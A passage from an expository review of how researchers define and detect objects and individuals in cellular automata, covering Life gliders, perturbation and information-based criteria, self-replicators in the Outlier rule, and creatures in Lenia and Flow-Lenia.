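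The choice can determine how many objects there are. Suppose two touching blocks are always either both present or both absent, with equal probability. A single block has an A of 0 and the pair has an A of 1 bit, so the pair looks like the individual. If each block is present or absent independently, each has an A of 1 bit. The aircraft carrier, a single still life made of two clumps, gets the same scores as the blocks that always appear together if it is always either whole or absent.

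nC does distinguish the pair of blocks from the carrier if the starts are all four combinations of the two halves being present or missing, each equally likely. For the blocks, the system is the left block. Its next state never depends on the right block, so nC is 0. For the carrier, the system is the left clump together with the dead cell that would complete a block. That cell becomes live if the left clump is present and the right one is missing, so nC is half a bit. This agrees with Life players, who count the blocks as two objects and the carrier as one, but only because the starts include broken carriers.

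Balduzzi addresses the problem by making all inputs equally likely and treating them as interventions, so that the score describes the mechanism rather than how often things occur. Rosas and colleagues object to a similar choice in earlier work by Erik Hoel and others, because it can give weight to transitions that the system never makes. In Life, a uniform distribution also gives very little weight to the objects of interest. A random five-by-five patch has about a one in two million chance of containing only a glider and a border of dead cells.

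Varley (2022) shows in *Flickering Emergences* that a system can have an emergent property on average but lose it in particular configurations. An average over 50,000 runs therefore does not establish that the particle description works in any given run.

Zenil, Kiani and Tegnér (2018), in *Algorithmic Information Dynamics of Persistent Patterns and Colliding Particles in the Game of Life*, avoid starts altogether by scoring a single pattern. They use its algorithmic probability, the chance that a random computer program would produce it:

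m(s) = Σ 2^(−length of p), over all programs p that output s

The pattern's complexity is then roughly −log₂ m(s). This can't be computed exactly, so researchers estimate it from the output of a large set of small Turing machines that write on a two-dimensional grid. They divide larger patterns into four-by-four pieces and sum the pieces' complexities, counting each distinct piece once and adding only a little for repeats.

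In a four-by-four window that followed a glider, the estimate picked out the glider's two distinct shapes; its other two phases are mirror images of these. In collisions, the estimate fell to zero when the gliders destroyed each other, stayed constant when four particles survived, and kept growing when the collision kept producing new particles. Simple patterns were also more common. Zenil and colleagues report that complexity explained 43% of the bias towards simplicity among the 100 most frequent patterns in a census of 50 billion objects.

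The method replaces a distribution over starting states with a weighting of programs, which depends on the choice of machine. Zenil and colleagues argue that averaging over many programs makes this choice less important. But as with Dennett's patterns, a difference of a few bits can still change the ranking of anything as small as a glider. Complexity alone also cannot identify objects. It separates a glider from an empty window, but random debris can score higher than either. The window is also sized to fit a pattern that somebody has already chosen, and it moves with that pattern.

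### The number of candidates

Without such a choice, an observer must search a huge number of possible divisions. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* notes that n variables can be divided into a system and an environment in 2ⁿ − 2 ways. A five-by-five patch of Life allows about 33.6 million divisions, and the 15-by-15 grid of the collider experiment allows about 5 × 10⁶⁷. These figures cover only a single moment. Complete local integration also requires checking every way of dividing each candidate into parts. A pattern of nine cells at two successive steps has 18 entries, which can be divided in about 682 billion ways. Biehl considers both this measure and Balduzzi's infeasible for large systems without substantial approximations.

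Rosas and colleagues' criteria take less computation, since the work for Ψ grows only in proportion to the number of cells, but they need a candidate to test. Balduzzi reduces the work by considering only divisions into two parts, and suggests starting with a reasonable guess and comparing it with similar groupings. On a grid with one glider, such a search could find the glider from a guess near its path, because effective information rises towards the right position. A guess too far away doesn't help in this way, because effective information on Balduzzi's map is zero wherever the earlier square cannot affect the later one.

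## Perturbing a pattern to see what holds together

The measures in the previous section depend on an assumed distribution over starting states. An observer who can edit the grid can instead change some cells in a single run, let the rule continue, and see what is different afterwards. Life players already do this when they remove one clump of a still life to find out whether the other clump is stable without it. This is harder with a glider, which soon occupies none of the cells it started in.

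### The glider as its own product

The cognitive scientist Randall Beer began to study gliders in this way in *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004). He borrowed the idea of autopoiesis, or self-production, from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. In their view, a living cell is a network of reactions that make the components the reactions need to continue.

In Beer's version, a reaction is one application of the Life rule, which takes a three-by-three patch and produces the next state of its centre cell. Production makes a dead cell live, destruction makes a live cell dead, and two kinds of maintenance keep live cells live and dead cells dead. The first step of the glider drawn at the start of this report involves two productions, two destructions and three live cells that stay live. All the other reactions keep dead cells dead. The results are the inputs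 for the next round of reactions, and the cycle repeats every four rounds.

Beer counts every neighbour of a live cell as part of the glider, which makes 22 cells, five live and 17 dead. This gives the glider a clear boundary, but the choice is partly a convention. In the first picture, the cell below the middle of the row of three is about to become live. It has three neighbours outside Beer's boundary, and if any of them were live, it would stay dead.

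A glider can take 16 forms, since each of its two shapes has four rotations and two mirror images. Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, mapped how the reactions in these forms lead to one another. The map has 352 reactions, or 22 per form, and 5,912 links. Thirty-two of the reactions lead to no others, because they involve cells that the glider leaves behind. Near the glider's edge, a reaction can have two outcomes, depending on cells outside the glider. The map records no positions, but a program could use the links to fit the reactions back together and recover the glider's shape.

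According to *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, gliders satisfy one interpretation of the two conditions for autopoiesis, which are that a thing produces itself and that it marks itself off from its surroundings. The second condition is essential in Life because dead cells also keep one another dead, so self-production alone would not exclude a patch of empty space.

### Which surroundings a glider survives

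Exactly 24 cells touch the 22-cell glider from outside, and they can be live or dead in 2²⁴ combinations. Beer tried all of them on an otherwise empty grid and checked whether a glider was still there one step later:

| | Shape at steps 0 and 2 | Shape at steps 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings tried | 16,777,216 | 16,777,216 |
| Glider survives | 72,440 (0.43%) | 22,496 (0.13%) |
| Continues as if alone | 8,320 | 15,456 |
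| Changes phase or direction | 64,120 | 7,040 |

The glider's first shape survives for one step in 72,440 surroundings, but a glider remains after two steps in only 4,458 of these, and after more than ten steps in 2,241.

Beer and colleagues later let the next ring of 32 cells vary as well. These cells matter because the glider moves into part of the area they affect. There are about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ arrangements with a glider in the middle, and the glider survives the next step in about one in 786 of them. The Life rule and the definition of a glider determine which arrangements destroy it, whereas models of living things often specify in advance when the organism dies, for example when the concentration of some chemical falls below a chosen level.

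These numbers make gliders look more fragile than they are in practice. They weight every surrounding pattern equally, so about half of the nearby cells are live, but the ash that gliders usually cross is mostly empty.

Beer's analysis agrees with Steinhart's definition about the damaged glider, because a pattern that leaves the 16 forms for even one step has ended. Beer found that the collisions Life players use to redirect gliders all destroy the original and create a new one. But some surroundings reverse a glider's direction in a single step, and it still counts as the same glider. An observer needs the list of 16 forms to apply this test, so Beer's work explains what holds a known object together but does not find unknown ones.

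### Robustness within a set of surroundings

Krakovna and Kumar (2021) proposed a more general test in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*. They wanted to define optimization for AI alignment without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its environment. Their test uses a pattern p, a set C of surroundings, and a property P that a grid may have. The observer pastes p into each member of C, along with a one-cell-wide border of dead cells, and runs Life. The pattern is robust for P within C if every run has the property P at some step. For a glider, the pasted area is exactly Beer's 22 cells.

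One of Krakovna and Kumar's examples is an eater. Let C contain grids with nothing but gliders heading towards the eater, and let P be the property that only the eater remains. The eater is robust for P within C because it absorbs the gliders and recovers its shape. They compare the eater to a ball in a valley, and a glider to a satellite in orbit, which does not return to its old path if a push redirects it.

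The observer never has to intervene after the run has started. If the starting surroundings include a glider on the right course, it will collide with the pattern a hundred steps later. This is convenient, but it leaves out some changes that an experimenter could make by hand.

A bad choice of P or C makes the definition trivial. For example, any pattern is robust for the property of containing that pattern at the start. Krakovna and Kumar first called the empty board an optimizing system, because small groups of live cells placed on it die out. They withdrew the example when they realised that the same is true of the empty areas around any finite pattern. They say that robustness is more impressive when C is large and P is small, but they do not settle how to measure either.

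The damaged glider meets the definition too easily. If the property is that some glider is present, the pattern passes whether the final glider is the original or a replacement. A commenter asked whether the pasted area should follow a moving glider. A coauthor replied that the area matters only at the start, and that finding the pattern again later might need a separate operation.

A simpler test is to make small, random changes to a pattern. In *Resilient Life*, Cika, Cohen and colleagues (2020) added or removed one or two live cells in many patterns and compared the results with the originals. Few patterns were resilient. The still lifes that did well by one measure of similarity rarely did well by another, and none was the most resilient to more than one kind of damage. There may therefore be no general score for how well a pattern holds together, even for patterns that never move.

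### Measuring descent in bits

*Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, November 2026) proposed a way to follow individuals through a run without a list of their forms. Doubrovinski supplied the main ideas and directed the revisions, and the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 formulated the definitions, proved the results and wrote the text.

The method relies on Kolmogorov complexity, which measures the information in a single object without using probabilities. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x, and K(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs y given x as input. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them. A million coin flips almost always have a complexity of nearly a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than possible sequences of flips. But a very short program can output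 the flips if it is given a copy of them as input. No program can calculate K exactly for every string, and, as with Dennett's patterns, changing the language can shift its value by up to a fixed amount.

Doubrovinski starts with a window, which is any finite set of cells at one step. The observer replaces the window's contents with each possible alternative, runs the rule forward, and looks at another window at a later step. Here δ is one replacement, v is the resulting contents of the later window, and z is everything else the observer knows: the rule, the two times, the position of the first window, and the state of the grid outside it.

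The first window transmits to the later one at level k if two conditions hold:

K(position and shape of the later window | z) ≤ k

K(δ | z, v) ≤ k, for at least three quarters of all δ

The first condition means that a short program can find the later window. Without this condition, an observer could gather scattered cells from wherever the information ended up and call them a descendant. The second means that the observer can recover from the later window almost exactly what they put into the earlier one.

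The two windows are separated if, for at least three quarters of the replacements, v shares at most k bits of information with δ. The threshold of three quarters keeps both verdicts from applying to the same pair of large windows. If both applied, at most a quarter of the replacements would fail each test, so at least half would pass both. Fewer than half can be compressed by more than a bit, so at least one incompressible replacement would pass both tests. For that replacement, v would have to contain almost all of δ's information but no more than k bits of it, which is possible only if the window holds at most about 2k bits.

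A lineage is a sequence of windows, one per step, in which each window transmits to all the later ones. The actual contents must also change slowly enough that a program of at most k bits can compute each window's contents from those of the next, and vice versa. Over many steps, the contents may still change completely. Lineages belong to the same individual if perturbations can pass between them, directly or through other lineages.

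Doubrovinski applies this to the ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one by one while someone stores the old planks and builds a second ship from them. A change to the ship before the work starts would affect both later ships, but a change to the old planks once they are in storage affects only the second ship. One individual has become two, and there is no further fact about which of them is the original. A glider running into debris would be the reverse case, in which two individuals become one and whatever comes out descends from both.

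### Two copies and four small automata

No measure of contents can tell two exact copies of a pattern apart. Doubrovinski distinguishes them by where a perturbation to each one spreads. If the observer alters one of two distant blocks, only that block's future changes. The same test separates the gliders in a gun's stream. Deleting one glider does not affect the rest, so each is a separate object even though snapshots of the stream thirty steps apart look the same.

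Doubrovinski proves that an observer needs both interventions and a measure of information. Each half of the proof uses a pair of one-row automata that produce identical runs.

The first pair of rules acts on cells that each hold an upper and a lower bit. The starting row contains two distant copies of a string of q bits in the upper bits, and all the lower bits are zero. Under the first rule, nothing ever changes. Under the second, the upper bits stay where they are and the lower bits move one cell to the right at each step. Since the lower bits are all zero, this row never changes either. If the observer overwrites the cells of the left-hand copy with random bits, the right-hand copy is never affected under the first rule, but under the second, the q new lower bits move right and eventually reach it. A measure calculated only from the original run gives the same result for both rules, so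 it must be wrong about one of them.

In the second pair, every cell holds m bits, and the starting pattern uses only the first bit of each cell. One rule moves the contents of every cell one place to the right. The other does the same but keeps only the parity, setting the first bit to 1 if an odd number of the cell's bits were 1 and setting the rest to 0. The starting pattern looks the same under both rules, because a cell that uses only its first bit already equals its parity. The same interventions also have effects in the same places, since flipping any bit changes the parity. But the rules differ in how much information they transmit. If the pattern is ten cells long and each cell holds eight bits, a random replacement contains 80 bits. All 80 arrive under the first rule, but only ten under the second. An observer who records only whether an intervention had an effect would miss this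 difference.

The proof shows that a good criterion needs both ingredients, but many criteria could combine them, and Doubrovinski does not claim this one is unique. Apart from what it takes to find the later window, transmission and separation are close to an older measure by Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani. An observer can count how many replacements lead to the same result instead of using Kolmogorov complexity, and the values will agree up to a constant.

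The measure also depends on a choice of distribution. It needs no distribution over starting grids, but "three quarters of all δ" gives every possible content of the window equal weight.

### One square becomes four

Doubrovinski's main theorem is about the parity rule on a square grid, in which a cell is live at the next step if an odd number of its four orthogonal neighbours are live now. A single live cell develops like this:

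```
step 0         step 1         step 2
. . . . .      . . . . .      . . # . .
. . . . .      . . # . .      . . . . .
. . # . .      . # . # .      # . . . #
. . . . .      . . # . .      . . . . .
. . . . .      . . . . .      . . # . .
```

After two steps, there are four copies of the cell, each two places from the start. Any other position can be reached by an even number of two-step routes, whose contributions cancel. The same happens to every pattern, because the effects of its cells add up. By the same argument, the copies are four places away after four steps, eight after eight, and so on.

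Suppose a parent pattern fills a square of side q, and four windows of the same size move up, down, left and right from it at one cell per step. At time steps that are powers of two no smaller than q, each window contains an exact copy of the parent. At other times the contents look different, but they still determine the parent. In the window moving right, the rightmost column is a copy of the parent's rightmost column, because only a straight route is fast enough to reach it. The next column inward is a copy of the parent's next column, altered by cells from the rightmost column. The observer already knows those cells and can therefore recover the parent one column at a time.

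From step q onward, the four windows are also separated. A change to one of them spreads at one cell per step, which is no faster than the others are moving away, so it never reaches them. The parent has therefore split into four individuals, and this count is the same for every threshold k from a fixed constant up to about q², the number of bits in the parent's square. Doubrovinski uses the length of this range to measure how robust the split is. For a small square, the range may be empty.

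The count of four depends on the choice to follow those four windows. Doubrovinski also asked which windows an observer would find from the parent's square alone, and required them to be connected and almost as small as possible. If they didn't have to be connected, half of the left-hand copy and half of the right-hand copy would together qualify as a descendant. At sufficiently large powers of two, every window that meets the requirements lies almost entirely in one of the four expected places. At other times there can be more of them. For a four-by-four parent, a computer search found 16 square windows at step 12 that determine the parent. Doubrovinski conjectures, but has not proved, that the number of individuals is still four from step q onward.

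A companion paper, *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (Doubrovinski, 2026), argues that the parent did not reproduce itself, because the parity rule copies every pattern. A true self-reproducer has a code and a machine. Changes to the code appear in the offspring, but damage to the machine does not, because the offspring's machine is built from the code. If the machine is removed, the code must not go on being copied indefinitely. If an observer deletes any part of the pattern, the parity rule still copies the rest.

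### Why the parity rule has no favourites

An observer can use transmission to locate a window's descendants, but not to choose which windows to start with. Doubrovinski considers all windows, which gives a nested collection of individuals, and then looks for the autonomous ones. A window is autonomous if changes to it reach a later window in full, while changes to the ring of cells around it have almost no effect on that later window.

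Perturbing a pattern cannot pick out anything under the parity rule, because the effect of a change does not depend on what else is on the grid. Any two windows of the same shape get the same score, whether they contain a complicated pattern or nothing. With a four-by-four window, changes to the surrounding ring leave no information in the right-moving descendant at steps 8, 16, 24 and 32, but at many other steps they leave 12 or more of the 16 bits it can hold.

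To select some windows over others, a rule would have to support boundaries. A membrane made of ordinary cell states is not enough, because randomly replacing the window's contents almost always opens it. A membrane that the rule itself makes permanent makes the problem trivial, because it cuts the enclosed region off from the rest of the grid, and an observer can find that region without measuring any information. Doubrovinski proposes a membrane that repairs itself after damage, but nobody has yet constructed a rule in which such membranes provably select the regions they enclose. Lenia's creatures, which researchers have also perturbed, are an obvious place to look.

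Doubrovinski compares the method with several others on seven conditions. These are the verdicts for three of the approaches, where a question mark means that Doubrovinski could not determine the answer:

| Condition | Doubrovinski | Krakauer and colleagues | Beer's autopoiesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells exact copies apart | Yes | ? | ? |
| Allows all the contents to change | Yes | No | Yes |
| Represents splitting and merging | Yes | No | ? |
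| Gives the same verdict in equivalent descriptions | Yes | Partly | ? |
| Uses both information and interventions | Yes | No | ? |
| Applies to a single run | Yes | No | Yes |
| Finds regions without being given them | Yes | Partly | Yes |

Doubrovinski designed the definitions to meet these conditions and describes the other entries as provisional, so the column of yeses does little to recommend the definitions. The last row also overrates every approach. Beer starts with a glider that people had already found, and Doubrovinski's method returns every window together with its descendants, without identifying which are worth calling objects.

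### Why a glider may fail

Doubrovinski proves nothing about gliders in Life, but the definitions allow some predictions. The observer overwrites the whole window, so its original contents do not affect the transmission test. On an otherwise empty grid, a window around a glider therefore gets the same result as an empty window of the same shape. Only the requirement that contents change slowly depends on the glider, and Doubrovinski proves that this requirement does not help with simple objects. A short program can generate the glider's whole run, so it can also supply the contents of any simply described window, including one that drifts through empty space. So the method probably cannot distinguish the test case of a lone glider from that of a patch of nothing.

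Both are likely to fail. In Balduzzi's experiment, the 512 possible contents of a three-by-three square had only five distinguishable effects on a distant later square, one of them shared by all the contents that never reached it. Transmission requires the later square to determine at least 384 of the 512 contents to within k bits. Even if the five effects were equally common, each would result from about 100 contents, and an observer would still need almost seven of the original nine bits to identify the right one. But they are probably far from equally common, because only four of the 512 contents are gliders heading the right way. If most contents never reach the later square, it carries almost no information about them, and the glider counts as separated from its own future.

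The glider is also too small for the definitions to be very informative. Transmission and separation are guaranteed to exclude each other only in a window that holds more than about 2k bits. For Beer's 22-cell glider, k would have to be less than 11 bits, which leaves very little room for a program in any ordinary language.

The method would work better on gliders if the interventions were gentler. If the observer only swaps one phase of the glider for another, or only chooses between leaving the glider alone and deleting it, the change carries forward perfectly. But choosing these interventions requires knowing what a glider is, which the method was supposed to discover.

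Whether two neighbouring blocks count as separate objects depends on the choice of perturbation. If the blocks sit side by side with a one-cell gap, deleting the left one leaves the right one unchanged, so by this test they are two objects. A second test replaces the left block with each of the 16 possible contents of its two-by-two square. In eight of these, exactly one of the two cells nearest the gap is live. Both empty cells in the gap then have three live neighbours and become live, and overcrowding kills half of the right block one step later. The right block's future therefore contains at least one of the four bits of information in the left square. By this second test, the blocks are less independent than Life players think.

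### Replicators in several pieces

An observer can also trace causes through a run without perturbing it. Hintze and Bohm (*Rethinking Self-Replication*, 2025) did this for the Outlier automaton, a two-state rule found by a computer search for unusual behaviour. Like Life, it uses a three-by-three neighbourhood.

They divided each step of the run into clusters, groups of live cells that touch orthogonally or diagonally. For every new live cell, they used the rule table to find which of the live cells around it were necessary to produce it. They then linked the new cell's cluster to the clusters those cells belonged to. The run began with one five-cell cluster on a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 cells and lasted 20,000 steps. The resulting graph has about 32 million nodes, each a cluster at a particular time and place, and 66 million links.

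Hintze and Bohm call a cluster a self-replicator if it leads to at least two exact copies of itself, neither of which descends from the other. A glider fails because its copies form a single chain. The first three clusters in the run passed, with very different success over the first 10,000 steps:

| Cluster | Copies | Further generations |
|---|---|---|
| c0, the starting cluster | 433 | None |
| c1 | 1,677 | One copy reproduced, near step 10,000 |
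| c2 | 2,439 | 15 generations in all |

Four copies of the original c2 reproduced. Two took 675 steps to form and two took 778. The slower branches produced more replications, 125 compared with 96, because the faster ones spread in roughly horizontal directions, where their descendants were more likely to collide. Across the whole family, Hintze and Bohm found 18 different replication times.

Between one c2 and the next, the pattern is usually split into separate clusters. These develop independently for a while, and some later merge. Some clusters contribute to more than one offspring. Hintze and Bohm conclude that the individual is the whole process, of which a compact cluster is only one stage. Doubrovinski's requirements would make such an individual hard to recognise, because a connected window containing all the pieces would also have to contain the empty cells between them, and smaller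 windows are preferred.

The evidence for descent is weaker than the size of the graph suggests. A link needs only one cell of influence, and the run started from c0 alone, so every later cluster, including the 433 copies, had to descend from c0. The stronger evidence is that c2 kept reappearing along separate branches for 15 generations. But the definition does not distinguish between copying done by the pattern and copying done by the rule, so under the parity rule any connected pattern would seem to qualify as a self-replicator.

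Hintze and Bohm also leave out dead cells, because in the Outlier automaton only live cells can give rise to live cells. They regard the absence of a live cell as a constraint on what happens, not as something the parent passes on. A graph built this way would omit all 17 dead cells of Beer's glider, although making the wrong one live can destroy the glider.

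## Continuous and reversible universes: Lenia and Critters

Hintze and Bohm could count copies of a cluster by checking whether clusters match cell for cell, which is easy in Life and its relatives because their cells have only a few states. An observer has to look for different things in Lenia and Critters. Lenia's creatures are smooth and fuzzy, and they never repeat exactly. Cells in Critters have only two states, but the rule never loses information, so colliding gliders can't both vanish as they can in Life.

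### One step of Lenia

*Lenia* (Chan, 2019) replaces Life's live and dead cells with cells that hold any number between 0 and 1. At each step, a cell first takes a weighted average of the cells around it, called its potential, U. The weights, called the kernel, form a ring. A cell at distance r, measured as a fraction of the kernel's radius, has a weight proportional to exp(4 − 1/(r(1 − r))), which is highest halfway out and falls to zero at the centre and the edge. With a radius of 13 cells, a common choice, the average covers about 530 cells, compared with eight neighbours in Life.

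A growth function then turns the potential into a number between −1 and 1:

G(U) = 2 exp(−(U − μ)² / 2σ²) − 1

Growth is highest when U equals μ, and σ controls how far U can move from μ before growth becomes decay. Finally, the cell adds a small fraction of this growth to its value:

new value = clip(old value + Δt · G(U))

Here Δt is the time step, and "clip" means that results below 0 become 0 and results above 1 become 1.

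The best-known creature, Orbium, is a disc that glides in a straight line. It lives under a rule with μ = 0.15 and σ = 0.016. With a time step of 0.1, five cells might change like this:

| Old value | Potential U | Growth G(U) | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.17 | −0.08 | 0.49 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.98 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 |

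Cells grow only if their potential is between about 0.131 and 0.169. A creature moves when the potential is in this range just ahead of it but not at its back. The last row shows why empty space stays empty.

Life is a special case of Lenia with a time step of 1. A cell's total is the sum of its neighbours' values plus half its own, and growth is 1 if the total is between 2.38 and 3.57, and −1 otherwise. The only combinations in that range are a live cell with two or three live neighbours, which has a total of 2.5 or 3.5, and a dead cell with three, which has a total of 3.

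### A catalogue made largely by eye

Chan reported more than 400 species in 18 families, including the Orbidae ("disk bugs") and the Scutidae ("shield bugs"). Selection was mostly manual. Chan ran random patches and isolated anything that looked like a creature, adjusted the parameters of known creatures until they turned into different ones, and edited creatures by hand, for example by flipping one side. The criteria for keeping a pattern were survival, long-term stability, novelty and aesthetic appeal.

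A program could also explore the parameters automatically, but it could select patterns only by whether they survived. Chan considered automatic exploration ineffective without artificial intelligence to recognise patterns. Other researchers have since used vision-language models to do this.

In this catalogue, two creatures belong to the same species if one can morph smoothly into the other as someone adjusts the parameters. Members of a species may therefore live under slightly different rules. To apply Chan's definition, someone must also judge whether the creature is still there after each adjustment.

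### Matching bodies that never repeat

Exact matching works for a Life glider because the glider has only 16 forms. Orbium can head in any direction, and Chan turned one by 77 degrees without any visible effect. Its smooth body also shifts slightly relative to the grid as it moves, so the cell values keep changing even when the body looks the same. A program that coded every frame as apgsearch does would list Orbium as thousands of different objects.

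Researchers instead use quantities that stay roughly constant. The simplest is mass, the sum of the cell values. Davis (2024), in *Discretization-Dependent Dissolution of Gliders in (Dis)Continuous Systems*, usually counts a glider as still present while its mass stays within 30% of the starting value. A glider is treated as having vanished if its mass falls below that range, or as having grown out of control if it rises above it. A program can apply this test to thousands of runs, but any pattern with a similar mass would also pass.

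Chan keeps the display centred on a creature's centroid, or centre of mass, so that a travelling creature appears to stay still. If it also rotates, showing only every Nth frame can make it appear to stop turning, which reveals how fast it turns. Many researchers also require bounded support, meaning that all the non-zero cells fit within a limited area. This excludes patterns that spread across the whole grid.

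Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, wanted to know whether a disturbed creature had returned to its usual form. Their program lists the non-zero cell values in a frame from largest to smallest, then averages the differences between this list and a typical list for the creature. Sorting removes the effects of position and direction, but it also discards the arrangement of the cells, so a creature with its cells shuffled would count as a perfect match. The researchers accept this because their measure only has to distinguish the creature from an empty grid, an explosion or a different stable form.

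They set each creature's threshold by taking 5,400 snapshots from runs in 90 starting directions, finding the median list, and measuring its distance to the farthest snapshot. A frame within that distance of the median counts as the creature.

Programs that search for new creatures need descriptions that don't depend on a known creature. In *Complex System Exploration with Interactive Human Guidance*, Morel, Moulin-Frier and Barla (2025) describe the final picture of each run by ten numbers: its average brightness, the proportion of cells above a tiny threshold, and a set of shape measures that don't change when the picture is moved or rotated. Their program picks a target description at random, finds the earlier run that came closest to it, and starts a new run with slightly changed parameters.

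Such a search can find only the kinds of variety that its descriptions capture. Morel and colleagues cite work by Etcheverry and others in which a neural network learns the descriptions. The network compresses each picture into a few numbers from which it can approximately rebuild the picture, and those numbers become the description. Researchers don't have to choose features by hand, but the network learns whatever features help it rebuild pictures, and these need not correspond to creatures.

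All these measures describe a whole frame, so they work best when it contains one creature. If there are two, the centroid may fall in the empty space between them, and the sorted list mixes both bodies. An observer would have to separate the creatures first. If they touch, this is the same problem as separating touching still lifes, but harder because the creatures have no sharp edges.

### Finding the systems that contain solitons

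Lenia researchers often use the word "soliton" for a creature that holds together as it moves, after the waves in physics that keep their shape. In *Visualizing the Structure of Lenia Parameter Space*, Hudcová, Dušek and colleagues (2026) still list "What constitutes solitons, and how to automatically detect them?" as an open question. Their method partly answers this by detecting which rules produce moving solitons.

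For each rule, the program starts with patches of random values on an otherwise empty grid of 100 by 100 cells. The patches are random polygons of nine sizes, with 64 starts per size, for a total of 576 runs. Each run lasts about 7,000 steps and gets one of three labels:

- Stable, if the grid enters an exact loop. This includes grids where everything dies.
- Metastable, if it does not loop but its centre of mass settles around a long-term average. Typically, activity has spread across the whole grid.
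- Unclassified, if neither applies.

Moving solitons end up in the third group because their centre of mass keeps moving. Hudcová and colleagues found that unclassified runs corresponded strongly to moving solitons across more than 100,000 rules.

They then sorted the rules into four classes by how the labels change with the size of the patch. Every run is stable in the first class and metastable in the second. In the third, small patches lead to stable runs and large ones to metastable runs. The fourth has the same transition, but solitons appear around it.

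The program has no stored picture of a creature, yet it led to new families of solitons at parameter values where researchers had not expected any. This is close to what the commenter on Altair's post asked for. But the program recognises solitons only by elimination. A creature that sits still counts as stable, and one that turns on the spot would probably count as metastable. In Life, the same approach would miss even a lone glider. On a 100-by-100 grid whose edges wrap around, the glider returns to its starting position after 400 steps, so the grid repeats exactly and counts as stable. An unclassified label also applies to the whole run, so it doesn't show where the soliton is or how many there are.

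### Gliders that need a coarse time step

Lenia's formula looks like a way to simulate a continuous law. It repeatedly adds a small change, as engineers often do when calculating a planet's orbit, using smaller steps for more accuracy. Chan's results for Orbium fit this view, since its mass, speed and other measurements level off as the time step shrinks, as if approaching those of an ideal Orbium.

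Davis found creatures that behave differently. A small glider in the rule *Scutium gravidus* survives with a time step of 0.3. It falls apart at 0.99, as one would expect of a crude simulation, but also at 0.2. Numerical precision can have a similar effect. With a time step of 0.24 and a kernel radius of 13, the glider survived 1,024 steps with 16-bit numbers but not with 32-bit or 64-bit ones.

Davis calls a glider non-Platonic under a given rule if it fails at some setting but survives at a coarser one. Of 16 combinations of glider and rule in Lenia and similar automata, eight were non-Platonic. Three more, in a simulated chemical system, were tentatively classed as non-Platonic. Whether a glider is non-Platonic depends on both the glider and the rule, since one Lenia rule supports a glider of each type. Davis found no easy way to predict which type a glider will be.

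One possible cause is that a coarse step effectively simulates a different law, which happens to suit the glider. Davis illustrates this with the Lorenz equations, a classic model in chaos theory. For one choice of parameters, the system settles down with a step of 0.015 but behaves chaotically with a step of 0.03. Another possibility is that some gliders are so close to the border between order and disorder that rounding errors determine what happens to them.

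Davis concludes that non-Platonic gliders do not approximate any ideal and exist only with the errors of a particular simulation. The definition does not establish this in every case, because it requires a glider to fail at only one finer setting. The *Scutium gravidus* glider fails at time steps from roughly 0.1 to 0.2, and another non-Platonic glider tends to be stable again at about 0.01. Some of these gliders may therefore exist under the continuous law.

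A non-Platonic glider, which disappears at every sufficiently small time step, is an artefact of the simulation if the law is the continuous equation. But Lenia with a time step of 0.3 is also a complete rule, as definite as Life's, and Life's glider isn't considered a numerical error even though Life has a time step of 1. The non-Platonic glider should therefore count as an object when the question is what a particular run contains, but anyone using the run to study a continuous world should first repeat it with smaller steps, because watching one run, however closely, won't reveal whether the glider depends on the step size.

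### Creatures that recover

Cool and colleagues used their measure to study what happens when a creature meets a region it cannot sense. They hid some cells from the kernel and calculated each potential from the visible cells alone:

U = (weighted sum of the visible cells) / (total weight of the visible cells)

Cool and colleagues placed four creatures from Chan's catalogue in ten environments with hidden regions of different shapes. They started each creature from the centre in 360 different directions and ran it for up to 2,000 steps. Three of the four tended to turn away from the hidden regions, Orbium most reliably, while the fourth usually died on contact. The team named the turning "agnosiophobia", or fear of the unknown. Nobody had designed or selected the creatures to do it.

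In one experiment, a three-by-three square of cells was hidden at each point of a creature's body in turn. Hiding cells on the right flank made the creature turn left, and vice versa. The largest turns came from points next to those where hiding the square was fatal. Large turns happened only when the creature became badly distorted and took a long time to recover. The rule has no preferred direction, so nothing restores the old heading when the body re-forms.

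The name may be an overstatement. Dividing by the visible weight gives the same potential as filling the hidden cells with the average of the visible ones. For a cell near the creature, that average includes part of the creature's own body, so the formula treats the hidden region as if it contained some matter. The creatures may therefore be turning away from this imaginary matter rather than from a lack of information.

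The experiment is more useful for deciding when a creature has survived. Cool and colleagues treat each creature as an attractor, a set of states to which the grid returns after a disturbance. They count a creature as recovered if its average distance from the typical list over five consecutive frames falls below the threshold. One of the four creatures sometimes collapsed into an oscillating shape in front of a hidden region, then re-formed and left in the opposite direction. It recovered by this test, but in Beer's analysis, a Life glider that lost its shape like this would have ceased to exist.

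However, empty space is also an attractor, because a small speck on an empty Lenia grid fades away, as it does on Krakovna and Kumar's empty Life board. Cool and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with known creatures. They also point out that there are far too many possible states to list every disturbance a creature would survive.

Gautier Hamon, Mayalen Etcheverry and colleagues searched directly for resilient creatures with sensorimotor agency, meaning creatures that respond to what they meet and keep their bodies intact as they move. *Flow-Lenia* (Plantec, Hamon and colleagues, 2025) reports that this took a combination of methods. Like Morel and colleagues' search, theirs aimed for varied results, but it set increasingly difficult goals and used gradient descent to reach them. Gradient descent calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the result, then adjusts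 all the parameters to improve it. It works in Lenia because the cells and growth function are continuous, whereas a cell in Life is either alive or dead.

The resulting creatures can get past obstacles, which is good evidence that Lenia supports tougher objects than Life's glider. It is weaker evidence that a program can recognise objects unaided. This kind of search needs a way to check that each candidate still exists and has not spread across the grid, and Plantec and colleagues say that defining this check is far from trivial.

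### What conserving mass changes

Plantec and colleagues made the check mostly unnecessary by changing the rule. In ordinary Lenia, mass appears wherever growth is positive and disappears wherever it is negative. In Flow-Lenia, mass can only move. The quantity that used to be growth becomes a measure of how attractive each place is, and matter flows towards more attractive places:

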